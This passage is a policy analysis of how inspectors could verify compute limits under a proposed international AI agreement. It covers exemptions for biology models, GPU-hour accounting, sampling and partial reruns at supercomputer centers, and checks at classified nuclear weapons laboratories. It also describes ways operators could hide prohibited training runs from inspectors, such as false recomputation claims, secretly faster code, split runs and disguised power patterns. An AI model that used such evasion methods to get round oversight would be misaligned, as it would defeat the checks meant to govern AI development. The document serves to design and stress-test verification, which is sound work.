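An exemption based on the kind of model should therefore require that training start from random weights or a declared narrow model, that inspectors have sampled the data, and that the output cannot express general text. Even then, it would be safer to presume approval for such runs, which the MIRI draft's carveouts already allow, than to exempt them from reporting. Reporting a 10²⁴ FLOP weather run requires some paperwork from its developer, but without a report, inspectors have only the developer's word that it was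 a weather run.

### A stricter rule for biological models

Evo 2 would meet all of those conditions because it started from random weights, was trained on DNA sequences and generates DNA sequences. An exemption for narrow models would therefore cover the kind that governments have most reason to worry about.

Models with no general abilities have already designed working viruses, so the concern is no longer purely theoretical. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built nearly 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. These viruses are harmless to people, and some could help treat infections.

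The case for a separate rule for biology models is strongest under an agreement with high limits. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* begin licensing training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP, so their general thresholds would not cover ESM3 or Evo 2. The MIRI draft already requires approval for any run above 10²² FLOP, so adding a biology threshold of 10²³ FLOP, the figure in the rescinded Executive Order 14110, would have no effect. A run of 10²³ FLOP takes about 70,000 H100 GPU-hours, and few biology groups use that much on one model, so a threshold at that level would affect few of them.

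Opponents can reply that computation is an even worse proxy for danger in biology than elsewhere. AlphaFold changed the field, yet its training took an estimated 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming its chips ran at 40% of peak. That is more than *Keep the Future Human* suggests in its comparison with GPT-4, but only about a thirtieth of the 10²³ threshold. A plant geneticist could pass 10²³ FLOP by training a model on crop genomes that nobody considers dangerous. The virus designers' extra training of their models on a small family of related viruses took little computation and would have escaped any of these limits. Other measures, such as having synthetic DNA companies screen their orders, may work better. A stricter rule would also bring inspectors into medical research and drug companies, where the training data may be a trade secret.

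Much of this dispute is about whether the danger comes from the size of the training run or from the data. Evo 2's developers evidently thought the data mattered, because they left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the public model further on such viruses. This suggests a two-part rule in which developers would report any biological run above 10²³ FLOP and would need approval for a run of any size that uses the genomes of dangerous human viruses. The second part would be much harder to verify, because a small run could fit on a single server.

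## Auditing jobs and accounting for a whole machine

An inspector only needs to show that a supercomputer's unexplained GPU-hours are too few for a prohibited run, and does not need to know what every job computed. Unexplained GPU-hours are machine time that neither a checked declaration nor a measurement accounts for.

In the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator subtracts from the machine's total time each part that a verifier has confirmed as harmless. Some evidence shows what the chips did, such as a rerun that reproduces a declared result, while other evidence only rules out certain uses. For example, an operator could divide a machine into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with links between pods that are fast enough for serving a language model but too slow for training one across several pods. This would suit a science center badly because large simulations need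 fast links. A pod of 128 H100s could also perform 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in seven and a half months.

The center in the earlier example has 10,000 H100s and 87.6 million GPU-hours a year. At 40% of peak in FP16, a run at the prohibition limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues takes about 702,000 GPU-hours, or 0.8% of the year. An H100 is twice as fast in FP8, and the draft counts every FP8 operation in full, so the same run would take 351,000 GPU-hours, or 0.4%. To rule out such a run, the center must therefore account for more than 99.6% of its GPU-hours. Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, accounting for 96% would be enough.

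### Room inside a checked declaration

Even if every declaration passes its check, an operator may still have time for hidden work. Scher and Thiergart give the example of recomputation. The backward pass of training needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many programs discard some and recalculate them. An operator might declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the verifier accepts recomputation as the explanation for the difference, a dishonest operator who recomputed nothing could use the extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a second model, at five times MIRI's limit.

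A cap on recomputation would narrow this gap. Repeating the whole forward pass once adds 2 FLOP to the usual 6 per parameter per token, so an operator who claims that recomputation added more than a third should have to explain why. Baker and colleagues consider such a cap, but note that banning recomputation altogether would make training much less efficient.

Slow programs leave a similar gap, which is harder to close for simulations than for language models. Suppose the center declares 10 million GPU-hours of ocean modeling, and the inspector confirms that the results are genuine. If the center had secretly made the program 8% faster, it would have needed only 9.26 million GPU-hours, and the other 740,000 would be enough for a prohibited run. For language models, an inspector can compare the declared speed with the 6-FLOP rule and with published results, but there is no published figure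 for how fast a doctoral student's ocean code could run.

### The audit in order

The table lists the steps of an audit and what each would reveal about the center and its users.

| Step | Access the inspector needs | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the chip inventory | Machine rooms, storerooms, serial numbers, cameras | Layout and physical security of the site |
| 2. Reconcile hours with capacity | Scheduler logs, power meters | Who used the machine, when and how much |
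| 3. Compare declarations with telemetry | Chip counters and power readings for each job | How users' programs perform, and often which programs they are |
| 4. Draw a sample | A job list that the center can no longer change | Almost nothing new |
| 5. Inspect code or rerun part of a job | Source code, input files, saved states, machine time | Unpublished methods and data |
| 6. Resolve anomalies | Interviews, further files, sometimes a pause | Research plans, and disputes within a project |
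| 7. Carry the balance forward | Results of earlier audits | Long-term patterns of use |

The first four steps reveal little that most science centers would consider secret, and some centers already publish the names and hours of their projects. The fifth step exposes most of the sensitive material, which is a reason to apply it only to a sample.

### Counting chips and hours

The inventory must be accurate to better than 1%. Running all year, 81 undeclared H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in FP16, and 41 could do it in FP8. Inspectors would read each chip's serial number and compare it with the manufacturer's records. Scher and Thiergart propose then using cameras and jointly monitored doors to ensure that no one adds or removes chips. Baker and colleagues borrow another practice from nuclear inspectors, who visit a plant during construction to check that it has no hidden rooms.

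Broken chips need their own records. A center of this size replaces chips regularly, and a chip it has written off as broken might be working in another building. Inspectors could keep the failed chips or watch the center destroy them.

The next step is to account for every hour of every chip. The scheduler's log shows when each node was running a job, idle or under repair. A power meter on each rack provides a rough check, because a chip that the log lists as idle should not be drawing several hundred watts. The center could also send the inspectors a hash of the log every day, which would let them detect any later changes to the log without learning anything about the jobs.

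### Comparing declarations with readings

The inspector compares each job's readings with its declaration, such as the sample page that listed training, number formats and node counts. A job declared as "no training" that leaves the tensor cores idle needs little further attention. Low activity still adds up over many GPU-hours. If 52 million GPU-hours of simulation averaged 1% tensor activity in FP16, the chips could have performed 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. The inspector should therefore check the average and also look for short periods of high activity on individual nodes.

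For jobs that do use the tensor cores, Baker and colleagues describe three ways to calculate how much time a declaration explains:

- Assume that the declared work ran about as efficiently as anyone could run it, and accept only the hours it would then have needed. This is hard on honest scientists. A group whose program runs at half the best possible speed would have half its hours counted as unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such users speed up their programs.
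- Estimate the total number of operations from the chips' power draw and compare it with the declared number. The estimate is imprecise because chips' efficiency varies with the work and even the weather. When Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, the speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, which is more than the 0.8% that a prohibited run would take.
- Accept the hours in which a job's power pattern matches the one expected from its program. This allows for slow code, but a cheater might compress the real job into fewer hours and imitate its pattern for the rest.

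The third method seems best for a science center, at least for popular programs. Scher and Thiergart suggest obtaining the expected pattern by having an inspector read the code once while recording the chips' power draw and network traffic. The inspector then needs only those measurements until they change noticeably. That would work well for a materials program that hundreds of groups use, but not for a new code that its author rewrites every week.

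### How many checks are enough

The inspector draws the sample by choosing a random chip and a random minute of the year, then checking the job that was running there. A job's chance of selection is proportional to the GPU-hours it used. If a prohibited run took up a share q of the machine's time, each draw misses it with probability 1 − q. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the number of draws n must satisfy:

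(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − q)

| Hidden run | Format | GPU-hours | Share of the year | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | FP16 | 702,000 | 0.8% | 373 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | FP8 | 351,000 | 0.4% | 746 |
| 10²² FLOP | FP16 | 7,020 | 0.008% | 37,000 |
| 10²² FLOP | FP8 | 3,510 | 0.004% | 75,000 |

About one check a day would therefore be enough to look for an FP16 run at MIRI's prohibition limit. Looking for an undeclared run at the monitoring limit of 10²² FLOP would take more than 100 checks a day, so inspectors would have to rely on automatic readings for runs of that size.

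With draws by time, a center also can't make a run harder to find by splitting it into smaller jobs. A center could split the 10²⁴ FLOP run into 15 jobs, each using 1,000 chips for about two days. If the inspector instead picked jobs at random from a list of 100,000, they would need about 20,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding one of the 15.

These figures assume that a check always recognizes training if it was running in the chosen minute. If a check succeeded only half the time, the inspector would need twice as many checks. Each check must also verify what ran during the chosen minute. A center could run a genuine simulation for 92 hours, train a language model for eight, and declare 100 hours of simulation. An inspector who confirmed only the simulation's final result would miss the training.

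The center must also commit to its log before the draw, and both sides should contribute to the random numbers so that neither can steer the choice. Prompt checks could also let inspectors stop a run before the model is finished. On 1,000 of the center's chips, the run would take 29 days. With one check a day, inspectors would have a 79% chance of sampling it by day 15.

### Repeating part of a job

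At a science center, the inspector can often begin by reading the code. Many research programs are public, and someone who knows the field can tell whether a program updates a neural network's weights. The inspector should also confirm that the program file matches the one recorded when the job started, since the center could show one program and run another.

A partial rerun is stronger evidence. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains that repeating a whole training run would not work because it would cost as much as the original, reveal the developer's data, and produce a slightly different model due to hardware noise. Instead, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and settings. The inspector can then repeat only the training between two saved versions, as suggested earlier for Apertus, and check whether the result closely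 matches the later one. The method comes from research on proving who trained a model, and other researchers have found ways to fool early versions of it.

One way to cheat would be to report a long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that a known formula generates from a short number. An inspector could then recreate the starting weights and check whether the model was new. Scientists who adapt an existing model would need an exception, based on the starting model they declare.

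Baker and colleagues extend the method to simulations, which also save their state at intervals. The inspector restarts the simulation from one saved state and compares the result with the next saved state. For a program that screens millions of possible drugs, the inspector can repeat the calculation for a random few.

Simulations rarely repeat exactly, because rounding makes the order of addition matter. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. On a large machine, the order can depend on which node's result arrives first. In a weather model, these small differences grow until, after a few simulated weeks, two runs of the same simulation have storms in different places. The inspector should compare results after a few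 time steps, or ask for a slower setting that fixes the order of addition, if the program has one.

The same sensitivity could help expose old results that a center passes off as new. A center might save a real simulation from last year, declare it again and use the computing time for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest making a job's results depend on a value that the verifier supplies. In a climate model, this could be a change of a trillionth of a degree in the starting temperatures. The center could not have calculated the resulting sequence of weather before it received the value. Weather centers would have little reason to object, since they already vary the starting state to produce ensembles.

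Reruns can also use a lot of computing time. Suppose the average sampled job uses 2,000 chips and saves its state once an hour. Repeating one hour of each of the 373 sampled jobs would take 746,000 GPU-hours, more than the prohibited run. If the programs log enough intermediate values to compare, the inspector could repeat ten minutes of each job instead, which would take 124,000 GPU-hours, or 0.14% of the machine's GPU-hours for the year. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. The inspector should also time the rerun, because if ten minutes of declared work takes only nine, the declared hours are too high.

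It is also hard to choose where to rerun the job. Shavit proposes a small cluster that both sides trust, cut off from outside networks, and Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a similar data center that both sides have verified. But a simulation that needs the memory of 2,000 chips will not fit on a small cluster. For most open science, rerunning the job on the center's own machine would be more practical, with the inspector choosing the nodes at the last moment. The inspector would then have to trust hardware that the center controls, but could test it by repeating some smaller jobs elsewhere.

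Some input data will be confidential, such as patients' genomes, a company's engine design or a student's unpublished measurements. Baker and colleagues suggest letting data owners store the data themselves, hand it over only when asked, and keep it for a short time, perhaps days. The inspector must then draw the sample soon after the job. The same problem arises at many centers because they delete large temporary files after a few weeks to free up space.

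New hardware might eventually reduce what inspectors need to see. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure devices that issue a receipt for each job. A simulation center could combine a month's receipts into one statement that its chips ran no AI work, but existing supercomputers lack these devices. Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to tell AI training from climate modeling, and would leave some chips unmonitored until there is one. At the example center, even 81 unmonitored chips would be too many.

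### Three thousand false alarms

In addition to auditing a random sample, inspectors can use software to screen every job. Suppose the center runs 100,000 honest jobs in a year and the software wrongly flags 3% of them, roughly the rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured on short samples of mostly AI inference. Checking the 3,000 false alarms, at one working day each, would keep about 14 people busy all year. A prohibited run split into 15 jobs would add at most 15 flags, so even at a cheating center, at most about one flag in 200 would be genuine.

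Leaving out the smallest jobs would greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose 60,000 of the jobs average three GPU-hours each. Together they use 180,000 GPU-hours, which is 0.2% of the machine's GPU-hours for the year and too little for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP even in FP8. If the inspectors ignore these jobs, the number of false alarms falls to 1,200, but all 180,000 GPU-hours then count as unexplained.

Requiring a second signal reduces the number of false alarms further. If comparing program files cleared nine out of ten of the 1,200 false alarms, 120 would remain. If the second signal instead had a 3% error rate, like the first, and its errors were unrelated to the first signal's, 36 would remain. That is probably too optimistic, since an unusual program may cause errors in both. Requiring two signals also makes it easier to miss real training. If each signal independently catches 90% of training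 jobs, 81% will be flagged by both. The random sample should therefore include jobs that neither signal flagged.

Many of the remaining alarms will have the same cause. If an ocean model triggers the software 40 times, the inspectors can examine its code once and then check that the other 39 jobs ran the same program.

Baker and colleagues set out a series of responses to unclear findings. The inspector first asks for an explanation, then investigates the project more closely, and may later demand access that the agreement would not normally allow. In an extreme case, the inspector could ask the center to switch off the machine during the investigation. Researchers would lose 240,000 GPU-hours for each day of the shutdown, so an agreement should allow it only when the evidence is strong. Baker and colleagues also suggest asking whether a declared activity makes sense for the organization.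 An AI company that said it had spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations would look suspicious. This test is of little use at a national weather service, where a cheater would declare weather simulations just as honest users do.

### Carrying the balance forward

At the end of the year, the account for the example center might look like this:

| Entry | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 87,600,000 |
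| Idle or switched off, according to power meters | 8,700,000 |
| Simulations that left the tensor cores idle | 52,000,000 |
| Declared training, supported by reruns | 9,000,000 |
| Other tensor-heavy work, supported by code checks or reruns | 17,300,000 |
| Small jobs that no one checked | 180,000 |
| Jobs with unanswered questions | 420,000 |

The last two entries add up to 600,000 unexplained GPU-hours. At 40% of peak, that is enough for 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP in FP16, just below MIRI's prohibition limit, or 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in FP8, which is above it. The center would pass only if the inspectors could rule out FP8 training or answer more of the open questions.

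The 26.3 million GPU-hours of training and other tensor-heavy work are a larger source of doubt. If those programs could have run 3% faster than the center declared, the center could have hidden another 766,000 GPU-hours in them. At MIRI's limit, inspectors can't clear a machine of this size by accounting alone unless they can measure the speed of users' programs very precisely. Otherwise, they also have to rely on the random checks, which can still catch training inside a declared job. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors could rule out a prohibited run in FP8 even with 3.5 million GPU-hours in doubt.

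If inspectors reset the count of unexplained GPU-hours to zero each January, a center could spread a prohibited run over several years. Suppose 250,000 GPU-hours remain unexplained after follow-up in each of two years. Neither year's total is enough for a prohibited run, but the combined 500,000 GPU-hours could supply 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in FP8. Inspectors should therefore carry the unexplained total forward and reduce it when a group publishes its code or answers an old question.

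If the balance of unexplained hours never expired, even an honest center would eventually exceed the limit. Negotiators might stop counting hours after three years, since better algorithms would by then have made an old, half-trained model less valuable. The center could then leave an average of 117,000 GPU-hours unexplained each year, or 0.13% of its capacity. The unchecked small jobs already use more than that, so inspectors would have to sample some of them.

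### Adding up the centers

A government could also divide a run among several centers. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that inspectors will therefore need to check small data centers too. If a government split the 702,000 GPU-hours equally among 20 centers like the one in the example, each would contribute about 35,000, or 0.04% of its GPU-hours for the year. Inspectors who made 373 checks at only one center would have a 14% chance of finding that center's part of the run. If they made 373 checks at each of the 20, their chance of finding at least one part would again be 95%.

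Shavit likewise suggests treating all owners as one when they might be working together, but warns that the number of checks needed would probably limit this to the largest training runs. He calculated that finding a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere among 10 million advanced chips, with 90% probability, would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would take about 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take roughly ten times as many inspections.

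Unexplained hours also have to be added up across a country. If each of the 20 centers left 100,000 GPU-hours unexplained, each would pass on its own, but the total of 2 million would be enough for five prohibited runs in FP8. To rule out a single run, the centers would have to average no more than 17,500 unexplained GPU-hours, or 0.02% of their time, which is unrealistic for machines with hundreds of users. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow 0.2%, which is difficult but conceivable. A center that does not admit inspectors would make the national total much worse, because its entire capacity would count as unexplained.

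## Supercomputers that run classified nuclear weapons simulations

The laboratories that design nuclear weapons are the computing centers most likely to refuse inspectors. Their biggest machines use the same chips as supercomputers for open science, and some already run AI models. El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, running at 40% of its peak speed, could pass the MIRI draft's prohibition limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 hours.

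### Simulation in place of testing

The United States last exploded a nuclear device in September 1992, and the other four nuclear powers recognized by the NPT had all stopped by the summer of 1996. Their governments still have to judge whether weapons designed decades ago would work. Plutonium changes as it decays, explosives and plastics age, and factories replace old parts with new ones made differently.

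Weapons scientists answer such questions by combining simulations with old test data and new experiments. A weapons code simulates the conventional explosive compressing the plutonium, then the chain reaction, then the burst of radiation that sets off the second stage. Scientists adjust the code until it reproduces the results of past tests. They check parts of it with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, such as compressing a small amount of plutonium or fusing hydrogen with lasers. No permitted experiment covers the whole sequence, so only the code can show how the parts work together.

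The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that oversees the weapons laboratories, built its simulation program to address problems created by the 1992 halt to nuclear testing. NNSA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy 2023* (2024) describes almost three decades of this work. The machines now also support new weapons. The Department of Energy's budget request for 2027 covers seven warhead modernization programs, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* reports a new program to design and prototype advanced systems.

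### El Capitan, Tuolumne and Venado

El Capitan cost about $600 million and opened in January 2025. It runs classified work on the nuclear stockpile and other, unspecified simulations, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). El Capitan ranked second to China's LineShine in the November TOP500 list, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

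LLNL's computing center lists 46,080 AMD MI300A chips for El Capitan, each combining a GPU and a CPU in one package. Many sources still give a lower number. Lockwood's *El Capitan* gives 44,544 chips in 87 cabinets, while the laboratory now lists 90. Tuolumne, an unclassified machine in the same data center, has the same design at exactly a tenth of the size. Scientists use it for climate, drug and earthquake research.

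The AMD data sheet gives the MI300A a peak of 980.6 trillion FP16 operations per second, almost the same as an H100. At 40% of peak, El Capitan would deliver:

46,080 × 0.4 × 980.6 × 10¹² ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

| Machine | Chips | Status | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Livermore | 46,080 MI300A | Classified | 15 hours | 64 days |
| Tuolumne, Livermore | 4,608 MI300A | Unclassified | 6.4 days | 1.8 years |
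| Venado, Los Alamos | 2,560 GH200 | Classified since 2025 | 11 days | 3.1 years |

LLNL's figure for El Capitan's 16-bit peak is 40% of AMD's per-chip figure multiplied by the number of chips, and LLNL's page doesn't explain the difference. At LLNL's figure, the two runs would take 38 hours and 159 days. An inspector should plan for the shorter times implied by AMD's figure. The chips are twice as fast in FP8 as in 16-bit.

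Los Alamos opened the Venado supercomputer in 2024 for unclassified work on materials, disease and power grids. The following year it moved Venado to a classified network, as it had always planned. An inspector who had full access to Venado before the move would therefore have lost that access.

Los Alamos will soon get much more computing power from two planned systems, Mission and Vision. NVIDIA describes Mission as a machine for national security work and Vision as one for open science. NNSA (2026) expects both to be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028 but gives no chip counts.

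### Weapons computing in other countries

Other weapons states publish less. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, has entered its EXA1 machine in the TOP500, including a part built from GH200 chips. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment says little about the size of its current systems. Russia's weapons laboratory at Sarov has had a supercomputer capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second since 2011. In 2018, authorities detained engineers there for trying to mine cryptocurrency on it. The engineers were reportedly discovered when they connected the machine to the internet, which someone hiding a training run would not need to do.

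It is hard to say which Chinese supercomputers count as weapons computers. In 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the national centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin because it believed their Tianhe supercomputers were used in nuclear explosive work. In 2021 it extended the restrictions to the Shenzhen center, which now houses LineShine, citing support for China's military. If the department was right, China runs weapons codes on machines that ordinary scientists also use. An exemption for weapons computing might then cover LineShine, the fastest supercomputer in the TOP500.

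### AI at the weapons laboratories

In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, on its classified network. The planned work included studying plutonium aging and safeguards against biological threats. Researchers at all three American weapons laboratories share the machine, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*.

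Running o3 is inference, so it would not count toward a training limit. But the laboratory needs a copy of a model's weights to run it on a closed network, and someone could train that copy further. The MIRI draft limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, which Venado could reach in 27 hours and El Capitan in an hour and a half.

The weapons program also uses AI in its engineering. NNSA's *ASC Newsletter* describes engineers using machine-learning tools to update a structural model for the W93, a planned submarine warhead. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) presented Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle developed with AI and supercomputer simulations. The agency has asked companies how to build advanced AI into its core operations and speed up weapons development, according to ExecutiveGov.

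These examples fall well short of frontier training, and no public source shows a weapons laboratory training a frontier model. But the National Academies expected that future stockpile work might involve "highly expensive training of large models". Thuc Hoang, who runs NNSA's simulation program, told HBR Analytic Services that AI training needs high-performance computing. Livermore's computing technology chief made a similar point about El Capitan in Computer Weekly and welcomed the chance to combine AI with the laboratory's usual simulations. An inspector therefore can't assume that a weapons computer runs only simulations.

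### Secrets in the job records

A weapons code contains decades of test results in its equations and adjusted coefficients. Anyone who read it could learn how to design a better bomb. The NPT forbids the five recognized weapons states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons, so they could not lawfully show such a code to an inspector from most countries. American law also restricts sharing nuclear design information, even with allies.

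Less detailed records can also hint at what a team is studying. Halving the width of the cells in a three-dimensional simulation creates eight times as many cells and usually requires twice as many time steps, so the job takes 16 times as much computation. An inspector who saw a team's jobs grow 16-fold could guess that the team had begun to study smaller features, such as cracks or joints.

Timing is probably the most sensitive part of an ordinary job log. A sudden rush of large jobs soon after technicians took apart an old warhead might mean they had found a fault. A steady rise over months might show when a new design reached a particular stage. The United States publishes the names of its warhead programs, but an adversary would learn more from knowing the week in which design work intensified.

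Power readings raise a similar problem. As described earlier, researchers identified several programs from a single sensor on a rack's power supply. Any measurement good enough to separate simulation from AI training might also separate one weapons code from another, or show how long each phase of a calculation lasts. It is unclear whether it could reveal anything about the weapon itself, and a weapons laboratory would be reluctant to test this with foreign inspectors.

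### Ways to check a closed machine

| Option | What it proves | What it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion with a cap on chips | The most the machine could have trained | Size of the machine |
| Power measurement outside the machine room | When the machine was busy, and roughly how busy | Timing of large jobs |
| Baselines from an unclassified sister machine | What AI training looks like on the same chips | Almost nothing |
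| Hardware limited to FP64 | That training would be slower | That the codes can manage with FP64 |
| Managed access | That the places and records shown match the declaration | Whatever the host fails to cover |
| Information barrier | A yes or no to an agreed question | Only the answer, if the device is sound |
| Verified shutdown | That nothing ran | Layout of the site |

The simplest option is to exempt classified supercomputers below a size cap, but a low training limit would require a very small cap. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap would be about 80 H100s, and El Capitan is equivalent to about 45,700. The cap could be 8,000 H100s for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and 80,000 for 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be high enough to exempt El Capitan.

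Inspectors could enforce a cap on chips from outside the site's gate. Scher and colleagues describe how the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors outside a former missile plant weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a missile. El Capitan's chips arrive in cabinets of 512, which are easy to count, but a spare chip fits in a briefcase, so inspectors would also need the manufacturer's sales records. Four cabinets' worth of uncounted chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks.

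Measuring power from outside would add little by itself. El Capitan draws up to 36 megawatts, and about 30 when it runs the TOP500 benchmark. A 15-hour training run is 0.18% of the year, and in hourly readings it would probably look like ordinary heavy use. More frequent readings might show the regular dips in power during training, but they would also reveal more about the weapons codes.

Baker and colleagues suggest handling the instruments as the IAEA does. Inspectors read the logs on site, under the owner's supervision, and send nothing out of the building. The owner can also take apart a random sample of the instruments to check for hidden functions. These rules protect the raw data but not the conclusions an inspector remembers.

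Tuolumne could make any such measurement easier to interpret. Inspectors could train language models and run open physics codes on it, and record the power pattern of each. This would show them what training looks like on MI300A chips without requiring access to a weapons code. If a pattern from El Capitan matched training, that would be strong evidence of a violation, but one that matched none of the recorded patterns could come from either a weapons code or a disguised training run. El Capitan is also ten times larger than Tuolumne, and power patterns may change with scale.

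Limiting El Capitan to FP64 would slow training less than it would on many newer chips. The MI300A's matrix units perform 122.6 trillion FP64 operations per second, an eighth of their FP16 speed. Under the limit, the machine would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in five days and 10²⁶ in 17 months. The limit would also prevent most of the AI work that NNSA wants to expand, and China would have to trust a restriction built by an American company and installed in an American weapons laboratory.

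Baker and colleagues also mention running non-AI work on chips not specialized for AI. Los Alamos already does this with Crossroads, a weapons machine with ordinary processors. Livermore could not simply remove El Capitan's GPUs, because they share a package with the processors. A machine without GPUs can also still train models, as LineShine has done.

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a government protect secrets during a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site that another member suspects. Under its managed access rules, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, limit chemical analysis to the presence or absence of banned substances, and restrict inspectors to some of the rooms, which they select at random. If the host refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way. No member requested a challenge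 inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so governments know these rules mainly from practice exercises.

One permitted measure is to log off the computers. That is reasonable when inspectors are looking for nerve agent, but at a supercomputer it would hide the computing activity they came to inspect.

A version for computing might work as follows:

1. The laboratory gives the inspectors a sealed list of the past month's jobs, with a code number in place of each name.
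2. The inspectors pick a chip and a minute at random, and the laboratory identifies the job that was running there.
3. Laboratory staff open the program on a screen the inspectors can see, with the physics covered.
4. The inspectors look for signs of training, such as a backward pass, a weight update or a library used for AI.
5. If too much is covered to decide, the laboratory offers other evidence, such as a short rerun with the low-precision units switched off.

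The fourth step is the weak point. A laboratory that wanted to cheat would cover its training code and call it physics, and the inspectors could not tell whether that was true. Someone cleared to see everything could, but the few people with that clearance work for the weapons state or a close ally, so a British inspector's word on El Capitan, for example, would not reassure China.

### Information barriers

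An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows only the answer to an agreed question. The best-known work on these devices began in 1996, when the United States, Russia and the IAEA started the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning its exact mass, shape or composition.

In the designs that followed, a technician places a sealed container in front of radiation detectors. A computer inside a shielded device checks whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons grade, and whether its mass exceeds an agreed threshold, and a light turns green or red for each check. The device keeps no record and shuts down if anyone opens it during a measurement. The partners built and demonstrated prototypes, but the initiative ended in 2002 without an agreement to use them.

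The hardest problem was getting both sides to trust the measuring device. The host worries that it will secretly store data, and the inspector worries that it will report a pass whatever it measures. A common solution is to build several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes another home to examine. The host keeps the used one because it has been exposed to secret information. The inspector can also test the device on a container with known contents.

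For El Capitan, the device would read sensors on the power cables, run a classifier and show a green light if no training above the limit had taken place. One yes-or-no answer a week would reveal at most 52 bits a year, far less than a job log. Inspectors could test the device on Tuolumne by starting a training run there and checking that the light turned red.

Computing is harder to check this way than plutonium, for two reasons. First, plutonium gives off radiation that a host can't easily imitate, but a programmer can change a training run's power pattern. Second, false alarms are harder to resolve. If an unusual weapons code turned the light red, the laboratory could clear itself only by showing the inspectors what the barrier was meant to hide. Before anyone relied on such a device, its designers would have to test it on real weapons codes, and only the weapons state could do that.

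### Shutting down all or part of a machine

Verified shutdown gives the strongest evidence, because inspectors need only confirm that no power reaches the chips. Shutting down a whole machine would also end the simulations that replaced nuclear testing, so no weapons state is likely to accept it. A partial shutdown is more plausible. With 16 of its 90 cabinets running, El Capitan would need almost a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but the weapons program would lose more than four-fifths of the machine while its workload is growing.

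### Gentler checks under Article VII.5

Article VII.5 of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets its Technical Body use different checks at different sites, based on how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, stricter security rules for visitors and less physical access for foreign inspectors.

The drafters expect that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring, and they offer less intrusive checks to make the agreement more acceptable. They still insist on verifying that such sites are not doing dangerous AI work. Article VII.3 of the draft requires chips that inspectors can't verify to be shut down, and it makes no exception for sensitive sites. On a plain reading, El Capitan would have to shut down if the less intrusive checks were too weak to verify its chips.

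The two criteria can also conflict. Both would favor a lighter check for a weapons computer that only ran simulations, because it would be sensitive and unlikely to train AI. Venado is just as sensitive, but an NVIDIA executive quoted in the Los Alamos announcement called it "a frontier AI factory". The draft doesn't say which criterion should decide such a case.

Scher and colleagues worry that different rules for different sites could hurt the agreement if countries see the rules as unfair. Germany would have to open JUPITER to full inspection while the United States kept foreign inspectors out of a machine with almost twice the computing power. In the 1960s, industrial countries without nuclear weapons likewise objected that NPT inspections would burden only them. In response, President Johnson offered in 1967 to accept IAEA safeguards at American nuclear sites, except those with direct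 national security significance. The offer helped win support for the treaty, although the weapons sites stayed closed to inspectors.

### The dispute over exclusion

The nuclear weapons states have a serious case for keeping inspectors out altogether. A leaked bomb design can't be recalled, and an adversary that learned of a fault in the stockpile might be tempted to take risks in a crisis. NNSA Administrator Williams (2026) told Congress in April that the United States faces two near-peer nuclear adversaries for the first time. One of them, China, would supply inspectors under the MIRI draft. Simulation also helps governments do without nuclear tests, so restricting it could increase pressure to resume them. If the agreement required access to the weapons laboratories, the countries whose participation matters most might not sign.

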